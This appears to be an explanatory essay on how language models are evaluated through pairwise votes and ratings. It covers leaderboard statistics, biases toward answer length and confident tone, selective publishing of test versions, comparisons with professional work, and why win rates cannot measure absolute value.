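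Public leaderboards also attract visitors who vote at random or to help a particular model win. Zhao and colleagues simulated both using 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. They treated the original votes as genuine, altered some and recalculated the ranking, assuming that the site's filters caught few of the bad votes.

When 10% of votes were random, one of three test models rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. When 10% of votes were hostile and always favoured the test model, all three rose by at least four places, including one that went from 36th to 29th.

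Random votes pull win rates towards 50%. If a model deserves to win 60% of its comparisons and 10% of the votes are coin tosses, its expected win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. This shrinks the gaps between models and adds noise, which can easily reorder models that are close together. More votes reduce the noise, but they don't help against hostile votes if the hostile share stays the same. For example, if one vote in ten always went to a model that deserves a 50% win rate, it would get 55%, a gain of about 35 Elo points.

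Random votes are hard to filter out because honest voters also disagree on open questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's votes produce a sensible ranking across many models, since people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. Ratings are also vulnerable to bad data, because a careless person can pick a random number and a hostile one can give every answer from a favoured model a 7.

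### What a comparison costs

A vote without ties carries at most one bit of information. A choice between A, B and a tie carries at most 1.58 bits, and a seven-point rating carries at most 2.81. Both ratings and votes are noisy, so they contain far less useful information than these maximums. A vote also adds less when the evaluator can already predict it. If A wins 90% of the time, one more vote carries only 0.47 bits.

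Comparing more pairs takes more work, but an evaluator doesn't need all 1,225 pairs of 50 models. Comparing each model with six others requires only 150. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that the choice of pairs affects the error. If the evaluator compares each model only with its neighbours in a long chain, errors accumulate from one end to the other. A well-connected set of pairs avoids this, and its error grows with the number of models at the same rate as if the evaluator had compared every pair.

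Shah and colleagues worked out when comparing is worth the loss of detail. Suppose an evaluator has n judgments to divide evenly among d items, and the noise is normally distributed. The smallest average squared error per item that any method can guarantee in the worst case is

> scoring: σₛ² × d / n
>
> comparing: c × σₚ² × d / n

Here σₛ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the noise in one score and in one paired comparison. The factor c depends on how widely the items differ in quality relative to the noise in comparisons. Comparing is better when

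> c × σₚ² < σₛ²

The condition doesn't contain n or d, so once there is enough data, the better method depends on how much less noisy comparisons are than scores, regardless of the number of items. If different people score different items, their offsets add to the noise in the scores, which makes comparisons more likely to be the better method.

The result doesn't give a practical threshold, because the proof only places c between two limits that are very far apart. With the limits from the 2014 paper, comparing is certain to give smaller errors only if the noise variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons, and often much more. In practice, a far smaller difference in noise can be enough. The researchers took five workers at a time from each version of three tasks and estimated the true values from their answers. Comparing gave much smaller errors for distances between cities,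 somewhat smaller ones for piano notes and slightly larger ones for spelling mistakes, where the two methods were about equally noisy. Comparing also ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks.

Shah and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to first measure the noise in each method by collecting a small sample on items whose true values they know. Nobody knows the true value of an answer such as a cover letter, so an evaluator of language models would have to ask people to judge the same answers again and measure how often their votes change and by how much their scores differ.

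## Do ratings and pairwise choices favour the same answers?

Pairwise choices and ratings can both be very reliable and still be biased, for example towards longer answers. One way to check whether the two methods measure value is to collect ratings and choices for the same answers. If the methods often favour different answers, at least one of them is affected by noise or measures something other than value.

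### How often the two methods disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise choices on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. For 500 pairs of answers, one group of 13 online workers scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. A different group of 13 saw both answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 for A and a 4 for B counted as a preference for A. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did both the scoring and the choosing for 42,000 pairs.

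The scores and the choices gave different results for 59.4% of pairs when people judged and 58.0% when GPT-3.5 did. That sounds as if the two methods usually contradict each other, but most of the disagreement involves a tie:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Scores tie, but the choice has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Scores differ, but the choice is "equal" | 17.5% | 19.4% |
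| Scores and choice favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Only the last row contains real reversals. They make up about a quarter of the disagreement for people and 15% of it for GPT-3.5. When both methods produced a winner, people's scores and choices favoured the same answer 66% of the time.

That is still low, since guessing would give 50%. But the scores and choices came from different people, who would have disagreed somewhat even on the same task. Bansal and colleagues measured this for choices by comparing one person's choice with the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Applying the same half credit to the table gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. People's scores therefore matched other people's choices about as well as one person's choices did.

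The comparison is imperfect because the table combines three people's judgments for each method, and combined judgments should agree better than a single person's. Some real difference between the methods may remain, but the figure of nearly 60% mostly reflects ties and ordinary disagreement about answers of similar quality.

The researchers also asked people to score both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. For 58% of pairs, these scores put the answers in a different order than the separate scores did. Both sets of scores used the same scale, so the disagreement must come from noise, from seeing the answers together, or from both, and not from switching from scoring to choosing.

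### Does each method favour its own kind of training?

Developers also use ratings and choices to train models. Bansal and colleagues tested whether the training method that looks better depends on how the answers are evaluated. They trained one reward model, a program that predicts how good an answer is, on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it predicted to be best. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

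When people chose between answers, Alpaca-7B's win rate was 33.9% with randomly selected answers. It rose by 5.3 points when a reward model trained on scores selected the answers, and by 11.2 points when one trained on choices did. When people scored the answers and the higher score counted as a win, the gains were 5.0 points for training on scores and 4.3 points for training on choices.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method of evaluation favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. The evidence is stronger for choices than for scores. A win rate from 553 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point advantage for training on scores could easily be chance. The 5.9-point advantage for training on choices is about twice its standard error. A developer who relied on choices would probably have concluded that training on choices was clearly better, while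 one who relied on scores would have seen no difference. All the models are far out of date, so the sizes of these gains are a poor guide to current training.

### Why seeing two options together changes preferences

Psychologists found similar reversals long before language models existed. In what they call joint evaluation, a person sees the options together, while in separate evaluation a person sees only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

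Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered about $24 on average, compared with about $20 for the larger one. That $4 difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between the two conditions was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Hsee argues that this happens because some features are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the difference in entries obvious, so it counts for more.

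Another of Hsee's experiments tested this explanation by changing only what people knew. It asked 202 students how much they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One had better sound but held only 5 discs, while the other held 20. The sound quality appeared as a distortion figure, 0.003% or 0.01%, which means little to most people. Half of the students also learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

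| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the range | $222 | $177 |

Which player students preferred depended on whether they saw one or both, unless they were given the range of distortion figures, in which case they preferred the player with the better sound either way. Seeing the second player had therefore mattered mainly because it gave them something to compare the distortion figure with.

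Ratings can also be too similar when raters lack context. Hsee and colleagues asked students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar test. When students had no information about the test, an applicant who scored 1,100 got an average rating of 5.1 and one who scored 1,400 got 5.8. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Similarly, two models can have nearly equal mean ratings because the raters don't know how good an answer could have been.

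People who judge options separately can rate a plainly worse one higher. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. A rater who sees only one chatbot answer may likewise mark it down for a clumsy paragraph without realising that the tidier alternative leaves out something useful.

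### Length and formatting

Completeness is probably hard to judge when a reader sees only one answer. A 300-word answer about renting a flat may seem thorough until the reader sees a 600-word answer that also covers the deposit. But the shorter answer may also look thin next to a 600-word answer that only adds padding.

Voters favour longer answers. In Scale AI's 2025 data, answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than their opponents won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

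To separate these effects from the rest of an answer's quality, evaluators add style to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method that Arena introduced in 2024. With length as the only style feature, it is

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × d)))
>
> d = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

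Because of the division, d measures the relative difference in length. Twenty extra tokens give d = 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The evaluator estimates g and the models' scores together from the votes. If g is positive, voters tend to favour the longer answer, and each model's score s then estimates how the model would do against answers of equal length.

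Arena's correction also accounts for the number of headers, bold passages and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In Scale AI's ranking, correcting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

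These corrections can remove real value along with the bias. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer, and many people find it more useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a preference for length from the benefits of what longer answers contain. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extend the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and note the same problem. A corrected ranking estimates how voters would choose if the answers had the same style, which may differ from a ranking by value.

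Automatic judges' choices may need this correction even more than people's do. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model chooses between answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by predicting what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, even though people's votes also favour longer answers.

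Arena and Scale AI analysed only choices, so their findings do not show that ratings avoid the problem. In Bansal and colleagues' data, neither method favoured longer answers. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and answers that people scored 7 were only slightly longer than those they scored 2. But the researchers had capped every answer at 128 tokens, which limited how much a preference for length could show.

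### Confidence and accuracy

Factual errors are hard to notice in either kind of evaluation. If two answers give different dates for the same event, the reader knows that at least one is wrong but not which. If both give the same wrong date, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They used hidden instructions to make five language models write more or less assertively. Online workers then looked at two answers at a time and marked the errors in each, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

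| Style of answer | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers had counted the fewest. The researchers checked few answers, so their figures are imprecise, and they knew what they were testing. Still, the workers missed most of the errors in the normal and assertive answers.

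Other workers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and more assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did.

The workers saw two answers together when they gave these scores, so the study can't show whether seeing one answer at a time would have reduced or increased the bias. It does show that asking for scores instead of choices isn't enough to remove it.

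In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found a similar pattern with answers they had deliberately made worse. Their judges (online workers, experts and language models) favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Judging accuracy separately from other qualities improved the language models' evaluations, but didn't significantly improve the online workers'. This makes sense if the workers couldn't see the errors, because a separate score for accuracy wouldn't help them do so.

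### Are choices easier to distract than scores?

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared how style affects choices and scores. Their judges were all language models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing any facts. The rewrite reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they chose between the answers, but in only 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7.

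A second experiment used prompts with strict formatting rules that a computer could check, and the researchers told the judges to consider only those rules. When two answers followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time and tended to pick the answer with the more distracting style.

Scores that are usually tied will change less often, so stability alone doesn't make them better. The more convincing test gave judges one answer that followed all the rules and another that broke some. Making the rule-breaking answer more assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy when they chose between the two, especially if it broke only one or two rules. When they scored the answers instead, their accuracy stayed about the same.

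People may not show such a large difference, because they are much more willing than language models to call a tie. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people's choices came out "equal" for 31% of pairs, and their scores came out equal for 41%. The answers in those pairs were not matched in quality, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for language models. But a judge who almost never declares a tie has to choose between equally good answers, and style is often the only difference between them.

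Tripathi and colleagues' result might seem to conflict with research on joint and separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues cite studies in which students rated lively lecturers who said little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Separate evaluation favoured style in this case because the students saw only one lecture, so they could judge the delivery but had no standard for the content.

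The results probably differ because the language models could judge substance more easily than the students could. The models had a list of formatting rules, so they could check one answer without seeing another, while the students had no such list. If this explanation is right, neither method generally protects against the influence of style. Scores should be less affected by style when raters have clear criteria they can apply to a single answer, and comparisons should help more when a second answer reveals what the first one lacks.

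### Should evaluators show one answer or two?

Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, which is an argument for single-answer evaluation. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the uglier pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, without the other pair to compare, the shopper can't hear the difference but sees the ugly speakers every day. Likewise, a voter may prefer the warmer of two replies, even though a user who saw only one would find either perfectly friendly and wouldn't notice the difference.

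But some differences matter even when the user doesn't notice them. Suppose someone asks what to bring to renew a child's passport, and the answer leaves out a form that both parents must sign. The answer is clear and friendly, so the user, who sees no other answer, gives it a 6 out of 7. The user would easily notice the omission next to an answer that mentions the form. Relying on the incomplete answer means a second trip to the passport office, so the rating was too high.

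Hsee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think joint evaluation is probably better for finding the option that is objectively worth most, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting how much someone will enjoy an option they will experience on its own. By this reasoning, single-answer evaluation suits a bedtime story better than tax advice. Many requests involve both kinds of value. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether either kind of evaluation is reliable.

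Real use also falls between judging one answer alone and comparing two. Someone who has asked several chatbots for travel plans has a rough idea of what a good one contains, even when looking at a single answer. Evaluators can give less experienced raters similar context by listing what a complete answer should include, much as Hsee gave students the range of distortion figures. They can also ask for the rating after the user has acted on the answer. By then, a user who has made a wasted trip to the passport office knows, without seeing a second answer, that the first left something out.

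## What can a leaderboard built from wins not show?

Leaderboard scores based on side-by-side votes predict how often people will prefer one model's answers to another's, but they don't show whether people find any of the answers useful. If every model's answers became more useful by the same amount, the leaderboard would not change.

### From votes to a table of scores

The evaluator first has to decide which models to compare. For SEAL Showdown, its public leaderboard, Scale AI favours pairs whose win rate is still uncertain and would become noticeably less so with one more vote:

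> chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(V / N) − √(V / (N + 1))

Here V is the estimated variance of the pair's results, N is the number of votes on the pair so far, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If two pairs have the same V, one with 25 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 100. Scale AI can follow this rule only roughly, because one of the two models must be the one the user is already talking to.

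The next step is to fit the Bradley–Terry scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Suppose people compare three models 100 times per pair, with no ties. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and A beats C 80 times. In a maximum-likelihood fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A has 140 wins, so its predicted win rates against B and C must add up to 140%. Scores of 0.576 for A, 0 for B and −0.576 for C achieve this:

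| Comparison | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 64% |
| B against C | 60% | 64% |
| A against C | 80% | 76% |

One score per model can't reproduce these three results exactly, so each prediction is slightly off. The errors can be much larger. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 60% of the time, all three models would get the same score, and the predicted win rate would be 50% for every pair.

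To get Elo-like points, the evaluator multiplies each score by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, and adds a constant. If B is the reference model at 1,000 points, A gets 1,100 and C gets 900. A reader can turn any gap back into a win rate:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

In Scale AI's ranking from September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led with 1,112.6 points and Claude Opus 4.1 was next with 1,093.6. On the standard Elo scale, a 19-point gap means the higher-ranked model wins 53% of the time. The last of the 13 models, o4-mini, had 993.1 points, so the leader would beat it only 67% of the time, a smaller difference than first and last place suggest.

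Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November results for a test in which people judge interactive 3D scenes built by models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1,318 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,271. If these are standard Elo points, people would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time.

The evaluator estimates how much the scores could vary by chance. Scale AI does this by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from its votes, with repeats allowed, and refitting the scores each time. The resulting interval for GPT-5 Chat's score ran from about 1,105 to 1,122. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Four models with scores from 1,066 to 1,075 therefore shared third place. Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth although six models had higher scores, because only three had intervals entirely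 above its own. These intervals account for the limited number of votes, but not for any bias in who votes or which scores a developer publishes.

### The choice of opponents

Fitting scores is more work than averaging each model's wins, but a plain average can put models in the wrong order. Suppose X has 1,050 points and Y has 1,000. Both play a strong opponent with 1,100 points and a weak one with 900, but X meets the strong one in 80% of its comparisons and Y meets the weak one in 80%:

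| Model | Against the strong opponent | Against the weak opponent | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 70% | 48% |
| Y | 36% | 64% | 58% |

X does better against both opponents but has the lower average. A Bradley–Terry fit would correct this because it gives more credit for beating a strong model.

*HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from the research recruitment company Prolific, solves the problem of unequal opponents by scoring every model against all the others. Participants hold a conversation of at least three turns with two unnamed models, then choose the better one overall and on four separate qualities. From 21,352 of these judgments on 27 models, Prolific estimates how each model would do against the other 26. A win counts as one point and a tie as half a point, so the highest possible score is 26.

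The score still depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a model has 20 points, 9 of them from its ten weakest opponents. If Prolific replaced those ten with newer models, and the model's expected total against them was only 5 points, its score would fall to 16 even though its answers hadn't changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, is first in the published HUMAINE ranking, but its score can't be compared with one from a pool of late-2026 models.

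Even a Bradley–Terry fit needs some overlap between opponents. If one group of models has never played another, directly or through a chain of shared opponents, the votes contain no information about which group is better.

### Selective testing and unequal sampling

A good fit also can't correct for developers who publish only their best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena comparisons and other records covering 243 models. It found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

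Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the score because each estimate contains some luck, and the version with the highest estimate was probably luckier than average. Suppose a developer submits identical versions whose scores each have a standard error of 10 points. The best of 10 will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a developer with both results could have published only the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

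Some of that second gap may reflect a real difference, and releasing the better version is legitimate. Only the part of its score that came from luck is misleading, and evaluators could remove it by discarding the test votes and scoring the released model on new ones.

It is uncertain how much developers gained in practice. The paper's simulations don't provide a clear estimate, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

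Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena had published a policy in December 2024 committing it to consistent sampling. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%.

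Extra votes make a Bradley–Terry score more precise but don't raise it by themselves. Developers can gain more by training on the prompts their models receive. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing its share from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-like prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. A model can therefore climb the ranking by getting better at the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors type. The experiment doesn't show how much any company gained this way.

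Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and anyone can check their argument about picking the best of several scores. They recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test.

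Scale AI's rules for SEAL Showdown address several of the same problems. The company ranks only publicly available models, keeps each new score up for at least 30 days and announces removals 30 days ahead. It also promises not to give outside parties the votes behind the ranking.

### Scores without a zero

Even with perfectly fair sampling, the scores would have no true zero. The Kelvin scale has one, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K. But a model with 1,200 points isn't twice as good as one with 600, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that a model's answers are worthless.

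The reason is that votes depend only on which answer is worth more. For any amount c,

> vA + c > vB + c exactly when vA > vB

Win rates and the scores computed from them can't show how much the models have all improved together. Suppose an answer from model A saves a user 5 minutes and one from model B saves 10, so the user votes for B. A year later, both models are better and their answers save 65 and 70 minutes, and the user still votes for B. If the same happens for every user and prompt, all the win rates and scores stay the same, although A's answers now save 13 times as much time. Scale AI's reference model would still have 1,000 points. In HUMAINE, Prolific makes the models' underlying skill scores add up to zero, so their average can't rise however much the models improve.

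The same holds if c is negative. The model at the top may only be the least bad, and the table would not show it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. That index combines benchmarks rather than votes, but in either kind of ranking the top model can still fall short of what a particular employer needs.

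Voters sometimes report how good the answers were, by choosing "both bad" or "both good", but a leaderboard loses this information if it counts either vote as half a win for each model. An evaluator could publish the share of "both bad" votes next to the ranking. If that share fell from 20% to 5% on similar prompts, it would be some evidence that users were getting more acceptable answers, though it would not count cases where a voter thought both answers were bad but still picked one.

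A leaderboard can show progress if an old model stays on it unchanged. If a new model beats a two-year-old one 90% of the time, people tend to prefer the new answers. But the win rate doesn't show whether the old answers were already good enough, or how much the improvement is worth to anyone.

### Professional work as a fixed opponent

A fixed opponent is more informative when readers understand how good it is. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the work of human professionals as the opponent. Experts in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their jobs and supplied a finished piece of work for each, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average.

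Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's, without labels showing which was which. One comparison took more than an hour. The work itself sometimes revealed that a model had produced it, for example when Grok referred to itself by name. For each of the 220 tasks in the public set, the researchers collected three attempts from each model and had three people grade each attempt, which made 1,980 comparisons per model.

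The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, according to OpenAI, which created the test, the figures were much higher:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Since the professionals' files don't change, this rise reflects better work from the models, provided the graders have kept similar standards. Comparison with professionals also shows the level of the models' work, which a win over another chatbot does not. Someone would normally pay a professional for seven hours of work, so a model that matches it has produced something with a known price.

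The figures count a tie as a full success, unlike the usual win rate. If a model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%, it is level with the professionals, but its "wins or ties" figure is 60%. The tasks are also easier to delegate than most real work, because the prompt contains all the necessary context and the model doesn't have to ask questions or respond to feedback.

OpenAI has not reported GDPval scores consistently. The result tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, contain none, an omission that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* calls odd.

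A fixed opponent also becomes less useful as models surpass it. A model that wins 98% of comparisons can gain at most two more percentage points, however much it improves. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% takes 70 Elo points, while raising it from 95% to 99% takes 287. The evaluator also has few losses to learn from. On 220 tasks with one comparison each, 98% and 99% differ by about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Grading mistakes may also keep the rate below 100%, since GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time.

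Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the measure has no upper limit because they could use the work of increasingly strong models as the baseline instead of the professionals' work. That would make it possible to tell models apart again, but the win rate would then compare them with another model, such as GPT-5.5, rather than with a human professional, such as an accountant.

Evaluators can try to use comparisons between models to estimate how a new model would compare with professionals. If an old model beats professionals 85% of the time, it leads them by 301 rating points. If a new model beats the old one 70% of the time, it leads the old one by another 147. The total of 448 points implies that the new model would beat the professionals 93% of the time. This prediction relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that leads add up, so evaluators should still test it with some direct comparisons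 against human work.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same tasks but calculates Elo ratings from blind comparisons between models. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 points. Readers can't tell from this score whether an employer should accept the model's work, because the leaderboard doesn't rate a professional on the same scale.

### Ratings describe a level, but it can drift

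User ratings can compare very different products because people rate each product on its own. The American Customer Satisfaction Index, a survey that scores companies from 0 to 100, added chatbots in 2026. ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026) reports an average score of 73 for chatbots in March, with individual products between 71 and 76. Constellation Research's *AI platform ACSI scores lag airlines, social media and mortgage brokers* (2026) puts that average level with energy utilities and below airlines. Side-by-side votes couldn't produce this comparison, because voters can't choose between a chatbot's answer and a flight.

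User ratings may not separate the products people want to choose between. In May 2026, the research firm MeasuringU surveyed 420 US users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using the System Usability Scale, a ten-question measure that runs from 0 to 100. Scott reports in *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat* that the highest- and lowest-scoring products differed by only 3.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant. All four scored above 68, the average for more than 500 products, so the survey did show that people find them fairly easy to use.

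A sample of this size could easily miss a real difference. If the users were evenly divided among the four products and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two products would have a standard error of about 2.1. Their average scores would have to differ by about 4 points to reach the usual significance level. The survey therefore doesn't show that the four are equally usable, and usability is only one part of what makes an answer valuable.

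Another question in the same survey showed a wider gap between the products. The Net Promoter Score asks how likely people are to recommend a product, from 0 to 10, and subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. Claude scored 28 and ChatGPT 7. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports YouGov net satisfaction scores of 56.2 for Claude and 46.5 for Gemini between March and July 2026. In the ACSI survey, however, Gemini scored three points higher than Claude. These surveys asked different people different questions, so a product's position depends partly on which survey a reader picks.

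MeasuringU had also asked the recommendation question in early 2025, when Lewis and Sauro (2025) surveyed 153 people for *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*. Claude scored 43 and ChatGPT scored 39. By 2026, Claude's score had fallen by 15 points and ChatGPT's by 32. The 2025 survey had only about 50 users per product, so each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Chance could therefore explain Claude's fall, but it is a less convincing explanation for ChatGPT's.

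The evidence does not show that ChatGPT's answers got worse. Its score on MeasuringU's two questions about ease of use and usefulness rose slightly, from 81.5 to 83.3. Its users may have come to expect more, or may recommend it less because everyone they know already has a chatbot. The mix of users may also have changed. In 2025, ChatGPT's users reported doing an average of 4.7 of the ten technical activities on a checklist, compared with 7.0 for Claude's, so the two products' ratings already came from rather different people.

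## What is lost when a large improvement and a small one both count as one win?

A win rate gives every prompt the same weight, even though a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a weak limerick. A model can therefore win most of its comparisons and still deliver less value than the other model, even if one person judges every answer and never makes a mistake.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A wins the first by avoiding a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units. Model B wins the other two with small improvements worth 0.2 units each. B has a win rate of 67%, but A's answers are worth 99.6 units more in total, or 33.2 per prompt. More votes on these prompts would not correct the ranking, because B would keep winning two out of three.

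The example is extreme, but much smaller differences in stakes can have the same effect. If B wins a share w of the prompts, A still has the higher mean value whenever

> A's average winning margin / B's average winning margin > w / (1 − w)

If B wins 67% of the prompts, A has the higher mean value only if its wins are worth more than twice as much as B's on average. That ratio has to exceed about 1.2 if B wins 54%, and 9 if B wins 90%. If both models win by the same average margin, the one that wins more often also has the higher mean value, so the win rate ranks them correctly.

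Clearer formatting can win votes on almost any prompt, while better medical knowledge helps on only a few, so a developer who trains a model to win votes may gain more votes by improving formatting. Training also tends to make some answers worse while it improves others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model on votes. The model improved on average but ended up worse than it started on 27% of them. We can't tell from the votes whether those 27% were the important ones.

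### Two judges who cast the same votes

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can pick the best available model for every possible judge if it learns only which of two answers to each prompt is better, no matter how many votes it has.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a tax question, model B writes the better birthday poem, and the models are otherwise identical. Nadia and Omar agree about both answers, but Nadia cares more about the tax question and Omar cares more about the poem:

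| Judge | Tax question | Birthday poem | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | A by 10 | B by 1 | A by 9 |
| Omar | A by 1 | B by 10 | B by 9 |

The two judges, Nadia and Omar, both vote for A's tax answer and B's poem, but A is the better choice for Nadia and B is the better choice for Omar. Because their votes are identical, any method that uses only votes has to treat them the same way. If it picks one model for both, it is wrong for one of them. Tossing a coin for each judge would sometimes be wrong for both.

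The developer in this proof has to satisfy a single judge, not find a compromise between two people. That judge may be like Nadia or like Omar, and the developer can't tell which from the votes.

The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but a method based on votes may still be right most of the time. Votes are enough if one model's answers are at least as good on every prompt. An evaluator can also add information about the stakes, for example by counting each medical prompt ten times. The result then depends on whether ten is a sensible weight, which the evaluator can't determine from the votes.

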